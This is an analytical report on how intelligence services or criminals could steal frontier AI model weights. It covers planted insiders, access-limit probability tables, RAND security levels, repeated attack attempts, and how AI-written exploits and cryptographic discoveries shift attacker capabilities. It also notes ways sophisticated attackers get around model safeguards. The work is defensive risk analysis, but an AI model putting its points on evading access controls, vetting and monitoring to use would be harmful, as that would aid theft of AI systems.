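Insiders have spied for years even in organisations that specialise in catching spies. Ana Montes passed secrets to Cuba for well over a decade while working in US intelligence, because she opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI calls the most damaging spy in its history, said he spied for money. If agencies like these can miss a spy for so long, an AI company with ordinary background checks could too.

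There are also known cases at technology companies. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2012 for stealing trade secrets before boarding a plane to China. In 2025, US prosecutors indicted a Chinese national who had worked for a major US technology company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say he uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. The US Department of Justice has also accused Huawei of using its legitimate business with US companies to steal trade secrets.

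These cases are good evidence that employees can take valuable information with them, but weaker evidence that intelligence services plant people in technology companies. RAND lists Jin as an example of candidate placement, but it describes an employee stealing files and gives no details of anyone arranging the job. An expert who gives planted agents a high score has to rely more on spies in government, such as Kim Philby, the senior British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, or on cases that are still secret.

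In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, hired hackers tried to collect sensitive information by looking at screens and desks in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. This gives sceptics of shielding a good argument, because a state that can get a person into an office like these doesn't need to measure radio waves from across the street. The experiment doesn't show how the hackers would have done in an office that had trained its staff and searched its visitors.

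An insider's main advantage at a guarded data centre is that the guards let them in. The SL4 list therefore requires further approval before any one or two people can physically reach the weights, and the SL5 list bars anyone from working on the system alone. Companies can also divide up their algorithmic insights so that a planted agent learns only some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such agents to remain hard to detect, and describe strict vetting as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

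Coworkers sometimes notice worrying behaviour, but not reliably. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. That figure may be too high for spies in general, since the study leaves out everyone who was never caught. Intelligence services keep their successes secret, and employees who turn down an approach may not recognise it or may prefer not to report it. The outcome of an approach can also depend on one person's debts, beliefs or family, so it is very difficult to estimate a probability from past cases.

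### How many people should be able to reach the weights?

Every additional person with access is someone an intelligence service could recruit or impersonate. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

Most companies would have had to change a lot even to meet less demanding targets. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. RAND's SL3 list sets three limits, depending on what people can do:

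- 100 people may run any code they like on the weights, but only through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

The argument for a very small group is that an intelligence service needs to recruit or coerce only one member. A company can get to know 20 people well, check on them regularly and help them if they run into debt or receive threats, but it can't do that for 1,000.

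The opponents' best argument is that researchers need to look inside a model to improve or understand it. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for finding errors and studying models don't meet the SL3 rules because they give full access to the weights. If only 20 people could do this work, everyone else would have to wait for them. Frustrated staff might then make unofficial copies, which would be easier to steal than the original.

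As a compromise, RAND suggests giving more people limited access through software that makes copying a model difficult. An employee who can only send questions to a model is much less of a risk than one who can copy it. Someone who wants 20 people to have access may agree with someone who wants 1,000, if the first is counting people who can copy the model and the second is counting everyone who uses it. They would still have to settle how many researchers need a level of access between those two, and whether the software would stop a skilled insider.

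### The chance that a group includes an agent

If each person independently has the same chance *p* of being compromised, the probability that a group of *n* people includes at least one compromised person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Dean starts with a rate of 0.5 percent for US staff and assumes it will peak at 1 percent in 2026. The table also includes a more optimistic rate of 0.1 percent.

| People with access | If 0.1 percent are compromised | If 0.5 percent are compromised | If 1 percent are compromised |
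|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

At Dean's starting rate, cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the chance of having an agent in the group from about 63 percent to 10 percent. At 1,000 people, the company should assume it has one. These results support the experts who want a very small group only if the rate and the assumption of independence are roughly right.

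The 0.5 percent rate is based on the comparison with the Manhattan Project, not on data from AI companies. It implies about five spies among the project's 1,000 most important people, a count small enough for chance to affect the rate a lot. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.16 to 1.2 percent, which puts the chance of at least one spy in a group of 200 between 28 and 90 percent.

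That interval doesn't account for other problems with the comparison. The count includes only identified spies, so the real number may have been higher. The rate also depends on whom Dean includes in the total, because the same five spies among 2,000 people would make it 0.25 percent. The Manhattan Project is famous partly because of its spies, so it may not be typical of secret projects. Its staff worked in wartime, when the Soviet Union was an American ally and some scientists sympathised with it. Today's AI researchers have different loyalties, pay and contacts abroad, and it is hard to say whether this makes them easier or harder to recruit.

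Dean's rate also covers employees with access to important algorithmic insights who are actively leaking them. An employee can pass on an insight in a conversation, but an agent with access to the weights still has to get them out, so the percentages in the table are not the chances of a theft. On the other hand, the rate leaves out agents who are waiting for instructions.

The calculation also treats the 20 people who keep their access as a random sample of the original 200, but a foreign service would not choose its targets at random. If it put the same effort into recruiting the remaining 20, each of them might be ten times as likely to be compromised. At 5 percent each, the chance that at least one was an agent would be 64 percent, about the same as before the cut. But the company can concentrate its efforts too. If closer vetting and support brought the rate for those 20 people down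 to 0.1 percent, the chance would be 2 percent.

It is doubtful that each person's chance of being an agent is independent of the others', because one agent may recruit a friend, or the same contact may recommend several people for jobs. Suppose the 200 people are 100 pairs of close friends, and each pair has a 0.5 percent chance of both being agents and otherwise neither is. Because agents then come in pairs, the chance of having any falls from 63 to 39 percent, though the average number is still one.

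That is a problem for a company that relies on people to check one another. RAND's SL3 list requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of the full weights, so a lone agent shouldn't be able to copy them. A group of 20 has less than a 0.5 percent chance of including two agents if agents are independent, but about a 5 percent chance if they come in pairs. A company can lower that risk by barring close friends, or people who got their jobs through the same contact, from approving each other's requests.

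## Would a state need or use its best methods?

An intelligence service that can plant an agent or read a machine's radio emissions may never do either, because using a stolen password is cheaper and less risky. Experts who estimate what a state "can do" to a company may therefore be answering any of three questions: which methods the service has, which it would be willing to use on this target, and how advanced a method it would need to get past the target's defences.

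RAND's feasibility scores combine ability and willingness in one number. Suppose a method works 90 percent of the time, but there is only a 30 percent chance that a service would risk using it. The combined chance is 27 percent, which is a score of 2. A method that the service would certainly use, but that works only 27 percent of the time, gets the same score. If the target becomes valuable enough to raise the service's willingness from 30 to 90 percent, the first method's score rises to 5, while the second's stays at 2. The published table doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

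RAND's experts gave a military takeover of the site a low score, below 3, even for top-priority operations. The strongest states' armies could occupy an office building, so the experts presumably doubted that a state would do it.

RAND asked whether the attacker would go ahead with a method "when necessary to steal model weights", so the scores don't show whether the method would be needed. A planted agent can score 5 even if most companies would lose their weights to something simpler first, so a high score for an advanced method doesn't mean that a company should expect to encounter it.

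### The record of ordinary methods

Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a rare public talk on how to keep state hackers out, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016). According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he said states' use of zero-days was "not that common". He said persistence and focus would get an attacker into a big corporate network without one, and other routes were easier, less risky and more productive. He mentioned infected email attachments, compromised websites, removable media and known but unfixed flaws. He also said NSA staff had sometimes tested a network, reported its weaknesses and returned two years later to find them unfixed.

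Joyce knew what his unit did, so this is good evidence of how a leading service chose to attack large companies. It is weaker evidence of what the service could do, because a service may leave a better tool unused when another method is "less risky". Joyce also said that the NSA had very few zero-days, which is hard to reconcile with its $25.1 million budget for buying software flaws in 2013. Getting in without a zero-day can still take a lot of skill. In the International Business Times' account of the talk, Joyce described searching for an "esoteric kind of edge case", which a company could easily miss even after fixing all its obvious mistakes.

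A US government panel reached a similar conclusion about a major Chinese operation. In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but didn't. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after this contributed to a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff that old keys were still active. Other cloud companies had security controls that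 Microsoft lacked.

The case doesn't show that ordinary methods were enough. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's systems let the group use it on government accounts too. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the key's theft, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

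The case does show that an ordinary precaution can defeat an attack even if nobody knows how the attack began. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would probably have been useless in 2023, however the group had obtained it. This is good support for experts who think RAND's SL3 measures would stop more than criminals and insiders.

When Microsoft disabled the key, the group almost immediately tried phishing, or sending deceptive messages, to get back into the same mailboxes. It may have had no other method as good as the key, or it may have had one but thought the mailboxes weren't worth using it on. The Cyber Safety Review Board also reports that Microsoft believed an earlier disruption of the group's covert networks had forced the group to use simpler ones, which were easier to identify. So a group may not use the best equipment it is capable of using, even in a major operation.

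The intrusions known as Salt Typhoon are a larger example. Chinese state-sponsored hackers have broken into telecommunications companies and other networks around the world since at least 2021, often through routers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), co-signed by agencies from twelve other countries, reports that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, one of them known since 2018, and other avoidable weaknesses. Investigators had not seen them use any zero-days. The hackers also used trusted connections between companies to move from one network to another, so a company could be at risk through a partner's poor security even if its own was good.

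But NSA, CISA and FBI also describe the hackers' first way in as "a critical information gap". If investigators know how the hackers entered 60 of 100 networks, and all 60 were entered through known flaws, the other 40 could still include zero-days. Zero-days may even be more likely among those 40, since a known flaw is easier to recognise than one investigators have never seen.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) offers some expert opinion on the same question. It reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, which sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, but only 16 percent named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. The researchers recruited people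 through professional networks and participants' suggestions, so the sample doesn't represent national security staff in general.

Only one of the survey's 58 findings mentions the theft of model weights. It comes from answers to an optional, open-ended question about the most significant gap in the US national security community's understanding of AI. Several respondents named specific threats and pointed out that poor cyber hygiene could make it possible to steal weights and weapons designs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't give the number of respondents who said this, and none of the findings comes from a question about how a state would steal a model. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the experts considered basic failures likely to be the biggest cause of such thefts, which is a stronger claim than the survey report's.

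Some of the 42 people who answered a separate section on cybersecurity made similar comments. Respondents expected AI to exploit weaknesses that most organisations already have, though they were comparing those weaknesses with new kinds of AI attack, not with planted agents or radio emissions. One said that the targets at highest risk were underfunded operators of services such as water and rural power, not well-resourced companies. These answers are therefore weak evidence of how a state would attack a frontier AI company with a large security budget.

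### Scholars who doubt the power of cyber operations

Several political scientists argue that cyber operations are harder or less useful than people often expect. Much of their evidence comes from sabotage and military operations, so it may not apply to an intelligence service that only wants to copy a file.

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets examines why states struggle to build military cyber forces. Besides exploits, a state needs skilled people, other tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can bring them together, and Smeets considers people the most important. A theft needs most of these things too. But this mainly limits newcomers, since RAND's top grade of attacker already has 1,000 skilled people and infrastructure built over decades. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about fewer countries, but not to worry less about the strongest ones. Smeets still takes cyber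 operations seriously, and he and Richard Harknett have argued that they can change the balance of power without military force.

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that hackers are limited more generally by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach, and control is how well the hackers control both the target system and the effects. Because hackers have to find weaknesses in someone else's system and stay hidden while using them, improving one of the three tends to make the others worse.

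Maschmeyer tested this on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. NotPetya, malicious code that spread by itself in 2017, took about six months to develop and reduced Ukraine's economic output that year by roughly 0.5 percent. It also got out of control and damaged companies elsewhere, and the US responded with sanctions. The same hackers spent twelve months on its successor, BadRabbit, and replaced the automatic spread with a fake software update that victims had to install. They had more control, but the code reached only about 200 targets and had no measurable strategic effect.

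The study leaves out operations that only collect information, so the failures in Ukraine are weak evidence that stealing information would fail. Maschmeyer reports that the hackers returned to pure espionage after BadRabbit, which suggests they still found spying worthwhile.

But a similar trade-off probably applies to stealing weights. To copy 2 terabytes in a month, a thief must move about 67 gigabytes a day. Taking a year reduces that to 5.5 gigabytes a day, which is easier to hide among normal traffic, but by then the model may be out of date. The trade-off matters much less for algorithmic insights, which are far smaller than weights.

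In a later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022), the same scholar argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If this applied to theft, top-priority operations might have less of an advantage than their budgets suggest. But importance can attract more money and staff, while urgency leaves less time for reconnaissance. A service that starts years before it needs a model can have the extra resources without the rush. The article was a reply to *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (Healey, 2022), which objected that the theory's pessimism about the usefulness of cyber operations ignored several key factors.

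In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet's complexity showed the advantages of strong states, contrary to the popular idea that hacking lets weak states threaten powerful ones. Rebecca Slayton concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2016/17) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she also estimated that both sides thought the benefits far outweighed their costs, so the expense probably didn't influence their decisions much.

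Much of Stuxnet's difficulty came from having to damage particular machines in a precise way, which someone copying a model doesn't have to do. Slayton's more general argument applies better to theft. She argues that neither attack nor defence has a built-in advantage, because the cost of each depends on how skilfully an organisation manages complex technology. She thinks attackers have done well mainly because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers often have simpler goals. Stealing a file is one of those simpler goals, but her argument is still encouraging for a company that can run its systems unusually well.

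Even an expensive method can be cheap to reuse. RAND gives the example of a Chrome exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state uses it on 20 targets, the average cost is $25,000 each, and another use costs almost nothing more. The main remaining cost is the risk of losing the exploit. If each use carries a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the expected replacement cost is $50,000 per use, which is trivial compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The state could lose much more if exposure also ended other operations that relied on the same flaw.

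### Weak targets or weak attackers?

When states succeed with simple methods, it shows that their targets were weak, but not that the states lack better methods. Suppose a simple attack can defeat 90 out of 100 organisations. One service has only simple methods, and another also has advanced methods that would defeat the remaining ten. If both try the simplest method first, they break into the same 90 organisations in the same way. The second service then breaks into the other ten, but if defenders miss those ten operations, the two services look equally capable in the public record.

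This argument doesn't show that the advanced methods exist, because the same record is just as consistent with a service that has none. Evidence about well-defended targets is more useful. The attackers in Operation Triangulation used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of a security company's staff, so at least one group was willing to use much better tools on a harder target. It is therefore risky to use a state's break-ins to neglected routers to predict how it would attack an SL4 company.

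The amount of skill a state needs also depends on what the defender does. If a company fixes its known flaws and retires its old keys, the simple attacks stop working. The attacking service will then move on to another target unless it is determined enough to try something better. States' record of using ordinary methods is a strong argument for fixing basic weaknesses first, but it can't show whether a service would move on or try a better method once those weaknesses were fixed.

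### What repetition does to a small chance

A determined service can also keep trying the simple methods. Joyce described his unit's approach as "we'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in". If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula used for the chance that a group includes an agent. An attacker who makes ten such attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, has about an 89 percent chance of getting in.

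| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 percent | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20 percent | 67% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Ten attempts with a 20 percent chance each are therefore slightly more likely to succeed at least once than one attempt with an 80 percent chance. This may partly explain why Joyce found persistence more productive than zero-days. It also gives a service reason to use methods that are easy to repeat, because it can send thousands of deceptive emails but can't place thousands of agents in one company. A company that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent is fairly safe from ten attempts, which have a 1 percent chance of at least one success, but not from 1,000, which have a 63 percent chance.

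These figures can be far too high if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose an attack always works on companies with a certain weakness and never works on the rest, and a fifth of companies have the weakness. Ten attempts on the same company then have the same 20 percent chance of success as one attempt, because repeating the attack doesn't create the weakness. In a less extreme case, half of companies have a weakness that gives each attempt a 40 percent chance, and the other half are immune. One attempt on a randomly chosen company still has a 20 percent chance, but ten attempts on that company have only about a 50 percent chance.

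Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and each failure has an even chance of being noticed, after which the company shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who plans up to ten attempts then gets in only about a third of the time. Monitoring can therefore help even if it never detects a successful attack, as long as it detects enough of the failed attempts that come first.

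The attacker may learn from failures too. If the first attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and each failure reveals enough about the network to raise the next attempt's chance by five percentage points, five attempts have an 84 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 67 percent if the chance stays at 20. Two experts who agree that a single attempt has a 20 percent chance could therefore disagree widely about a year-long campaign if one expects the attacker to learn more from each failure and the other expects the defender to.

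## How AI changes what attackers and defenders can do

Most of the expert estimates in this dispute date from 2023 to 2025, when experts pictured attackers as teams of people. That picture was still fair in July 2025, when about fifty people from government, industry and academia met in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed attackers' use of AI had been incremental. Criminals and states still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws because those methods worked, and one participant remarked that attackers made plenty of money without AI.

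In 2026, AI models became much better at turning software flaws into working exploits, and they found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. So a 2024 estimate of what state hackers can do may be wrong now, even if it was right at the time.

### What a budget buys

RAND's grades of operational capacity work as a single scale because an attacker's people, time, money and skill used to increase together. A gang with $1 million couldn't do as much skilled work as 100 people do in a year, because it couldn't pay that many people.

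AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken the link between an attacker's budget and how much work it can do. Suppose a skilled hacker costs $1,000 a day and an agent does a comparable day's work for $50. A budget of $1 million, the limit for OC3, then buys 1,000 days of human work or 20,000 days of agent work. At 250 working days a year, the agent work amounts to 80 person-years, close to the 100 in an ordinary state operation (OC4). These prices are illustrative, and agents can't do the parts of an OC4 operation that happen away from a keyboard.

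At the same prices, a top-priority operation with $1 billion could buy 80,000 person-years of work. So cheap agents don't by themselves close the gap between gangs and leading states, but they do let attackers do more harm with the same budget. A company whose defences only just held against a $1 million operation in 2024 can't assume they would hold against an operation with that budget today.

AI agents also make the grades ambiguous. If ten people use agents to do the work of 100, their operation is OC3 by budget but closer to OC4 by output, so two experts could agree on everything the group can do and still grade it differently.

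Most criminal groups lack the skill to write powerful exploits, and AI may now supply it. Money may not have been what held them back. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the NSA spent between $182,000 and $910,000 in 2012 prices on EternalBlue, its long-secret Windows exploit, assuming one to five analysts worked on it for a year. A well-funded gang could afford that. Yet brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for exploits of similar power, and those prices would collapse if ordinary hackers could write them.

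### Cryptography in 2026

AI can make rare skills cheap, as an attack on HAWK shows. HAWK was a digital signature method proposed for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

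Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking it, so halving the strength reduces the work by far more than half. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 steps. Breaking a 64-bit key takes about 2^64, or 18 billion billion, which is within reach of a large organisation.

No single grade on RAND's scale fits this attack. Its length was typical of an amateur and its staffing of a lone professional, while its cost fell within a criminal syndicate's budget. It achieved a result that public experts had failed to reach in two years. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real system. Anthropic also controlled access to the model, so a gang with $100,000 couldn't just have bought the same 60 hours.

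In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

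The US government had learned of the discoveries earlier. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. That statement does not rule out an attack that only a leading intelligence service could afford and could use on only a few targets. The same day, the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

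Outside experts were calmer. They told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to switch quickly. The companies' statement two days later is compatible with this, because a mathematical weakness can be far from a practical attack. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how far this one is.

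The discovery is also evidence about how much intelligence services are hiding, but it is unclear whether it suggests they are hiding more or less. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses had always existed, so a service with good mathematicians could have found them years ago and kept them secret, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. Alternatively, private companies may have overtaken the services in a field where the NSA once led by about 15 years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. That slightly favours the second explanation, but the centre is part of GCHQ and probably wouldn't reveal it if GCHQ had already known.

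### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Everyday attacks changed less. In November 2026, the same centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

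This is good evidence that thorough commercial security still works against most attackers. It is much weaker evidence about leading states, because noisy campaigns that use cheap models are the easiest to notice.

AI can also matter as much by making existing attacks cheaper as by making new ones possible. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth, attackers can make ten times as many on the same budget. A company whose chance of being breached per attempt is already small must then cut that chance to about a tenth of what it was to keep its overall risk the same.

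### A survey that events overtook

GovAI's study, by Halstead and Righetti, contains one of the few surveys of how AI changes what each grade of attacker can do. It focuses on worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is the "elite exploit", which must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely with an administrator's powers or higher, and work on more than 10 million systems.

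The researchers invited 33 people to take part. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered in July and August 2025. All 13 superforecasters and only four of the experts answered a second round in December and January. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. To avoid anchoring respondents, the researchers showed them a short version of the study without its estimates. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers.

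In the second round, respondents estimated the chance that different categories of attacker could develop an elite exploit within a year if AI made no further progress. Halstead and Righetti based the categories on RAND's grades, but applied them to whole groups and countries instead of single operations.

| Attacker | Authors' estimate | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional hacker | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
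| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Leading state such as the US, China or Russia | 95% | 94% | 95% |

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, but here the medians are almost identical for leading states and differ for mid-level attackers. This is probably because the question was easier. EternalBlue had already shown that a leading state could write such an exploit for ordinary Windows computers, and the question didn't involve a target with eight layers of defence.

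The median estimate for states like North Korea was 27 percent, but some experts put the chance at 1 to 5 percent and others above 50. Respondents disagreed even more about willingness. The paper put the chance that at least one group of ten hackers would launch a destructive worm in a given year, if it could, at 4 percent, while the median expert said 60 percent and the median forecaster 90.

In the first round, respondents had also considered a hypothetical AI model that anyone could download, that had no safeguards, and that would let a quarter of individual professional hackers write an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold, to 41 percent, and the median forecaster's tripled, to 15 percent. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the exact figures,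 because Halstead and Righetti found the respondents' estimates of total damage without such a model implausibly high.

The median expert expected this capability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. During the survey, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Models' ability to write exploits improved dramatically when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. They hadn't studied Mythos's exploits in depth, but thought it was hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet their threshold.

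No version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, so the assumption about access had not come true. The survey's conditional estimates are therefore still useful, since they describe what might happen if such a model became available. Its estimates of what each group can do without AI are less useful, because that baseline no longer exists.

### Could AI lift criminals to the level of states?

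Criminal groups have the most room to improve. RAND gave them a low score for access to zero-days at scale, and AI could easily make that score out of date. Top-priority state operations already had the highest possible score.

The Shadow Brokers created a natural experiment of sorts in April 2017 when they published EternalBlue, giving every hacker in the world a finished elite exploit for free. The exploit evidently didn't give criminal gangs the capabilities of an intelligence service. The two major destructive worms that followed both came from states, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia. The North Koreans had worked on a version of WannaCry for at least three months before its release, and the code still contained numerous errors.

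The comparison has limits, because the exploit was useful for only about three months before most computers had the fix, and some gangs may not have wanted the police attention that a worm attracts. A leaked exploit is also only one part of a worm, whereas a model that can write exploits can probably write the rest too.

Stealing a model's weights requires more kinds of work than releasing a worm. Halstead and Righetti note that espionage depends on a much broader set of capabilities than elite exploits alone, so their threefold increase in risk doesn't apply to theft. A gang with good AI agents may approach OC4 in software while remaining at OC3 in everything else. That should worry a company that relies mainly on software defences much more than one that also has guards and an isolated network.

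### Could leading states gain the most?

States can combine AI with the resources they already have. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. At that rate, if human labour were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. This would matter most to companies that intelligence services had been too busy to attack.

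Cryptographic flaws favour states even more clearly, because an attacker who can break a cipher still has to obtain the encrypted messages. States can intercept communications on a large scale, whereas a gang that learned of the same flaw would first have to get access to the traffic. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If an AI company sends encrypted weights between data centres, a state could record them now and decrypt them if it later finds a flaw in the cipher, although the model might be out of date by then.

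Safeguards on commercial models may also be less of an obstacle to states than to other attackers. Respondents to the GovAI survey expected safeguards to stop mainly lower-skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get around them. A leading state could avoid safeguards entirely by training its own model or stealing one.

Published safety tests don't show how large this advantage is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, compared its members' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. Most of the thresholds cover models that help people with little expertise or that attack without human help. The companies' frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Microsoft's is a partial exception because its highest threshold includes helping an expert, well-resourced attacker find new ways into well-protected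 systems. The forum thinks such attackers may get less immediate value from AI but could do the most harm. A company can therefore truthfully report that a model is below its threshold without having tested how much the model would help an intelligence service.

### Could defenders find the flaws first?

Defenders can search their own software with the same models, and fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable expected AI to let defenders fix flaws at a speed and scale that attackers couldn't match.

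An emergency in October 2026 partly supports this. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. But news of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass attacks.

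As far as anyone knows, defenders found the flaws first, and no mass attacks were reported in the next five days. That is encouraging about criminals, who usually want many victims quickly. It is less encouraging about states, because it doesn't rule out that one had known of the flaws for years or used them quietly on a few sites.

The PHP case also shows that a fix does nothing until people install it. Halstead and Righetti think AI speeds up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing fixes much more than it speeds up installation. They expect better models to help attackers most in the first two weeks to three months after those models are released. Defenders could start to benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. Both estimates apply to widely used software in general, and a company that installs fixes quickly can shorten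 the period when it is most at risk.

For flaws that nobody has reported, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether they find the same ones. The attacker in the earlier example, with 50 zero-days, has a 73 percent chance of breaking four different pieces of software. If defenders using similar models find and fix 60 percent of those flaws, 20 remain and the chance drops to 17 percent. But if AI also lets the attacker find 200 flaws, fixing 60 percent leaves 80, and the chance rises to 94 percent. Defenders would have to fix three-quarters of the 200 to bring the chance back to 73 percent.

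Nobody has published a good estimate of this overlap. Similar models may find similar flaws, but attackers can use different models, instructions and tools. The December discoveries don't show how large it is either, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say whether they had found the same flaws.

Software makers can check new code before release, which attackers usually can't do. This advantage should grow as old code disappears, unless AI also leads people to write much more new code than anyone checks. But organisations are often slow to use defensive tools. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable blamed regulation, the cost of integrating the tools and the many alerts that security staff already face, more than any technical obstacle.

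### The methods AI changes least

AI has very different effects on the methods that RAND's experts disagreed about. These are rough judgments, based on how much of each method consists of work that a model can do:

| Method | What AI can contribute | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days at scale | Finding flaws and writing exploits, which is most of the work | A way to reach the target's software, and secrecy |
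| Cryptographic flaws | New mathematical attacks | Encrypted data, and enough computing power |
| Social engineering | Convincing messages, voices and video in large numbers | An employee who responds |
| Side-channel attacks | Better analysis of faint signals | A sensor close enough to pick them up |
| Crossing an air gap | Better malicious code | A person, device or supplier to carry it in |
| Placing an agent | Researching the company and preparing applications | A person who passes vetting and stays loyal to the service |
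| Physical entry | Planning and reconnaissance | People at the site |

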